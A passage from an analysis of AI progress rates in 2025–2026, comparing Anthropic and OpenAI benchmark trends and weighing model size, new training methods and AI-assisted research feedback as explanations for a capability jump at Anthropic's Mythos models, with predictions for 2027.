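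| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22.4 |

OpenAI's staff also had strong coding agents in 2026, yet the company's rate barely changed after GPT-5. This is evidence against feedback as the main cause up to mid-2026, but it isn't decisive, because each rate depends on two uncertain scores and released models can lag well behind internal ones. The theory also has to explain why Anthropic's rate before the change was already higher than OpenAI's after it, and why reasoning training took a year to show its effect at Anthropic, which had released a reasoning model in February 2025.

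Model size probably explains part of the Mythos jump. The Mythos models are larger than the Opus models, so the April announcement compared a large new model with smaller old ones. Among the Opus models alone, the rate of improvement on Epoch AI's scale rose from 12.5 points a year between February 2024 and August 2025 to 17.7 over the following year, a ratio of 1.4, compared with 1.7 in the table. Size may explain more than this comparison suggests, since developers can use a large model to train smaller ones.

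A jump from scale and an acceleration from feedback could both have happened. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matches the data quite well. A jump with no change of pace wouldn't fit the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models.

The explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If the cause was a new training method or a one-time move to larger models, Anthropic's progress should follow a straight line, perhaps steeper than before, until the gains run out. Feedback should make the line curve upwards as each model speeds up work on the next, unless research gets harder at the same rate. In that case, other developers with equally good AI assistants should also speed up, even if they discover nothing new. Anthropic could find out sooner by limiting some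 research teams to last year's models for a few months and comparing their output with that of other teams, though this would slow part of its own research.
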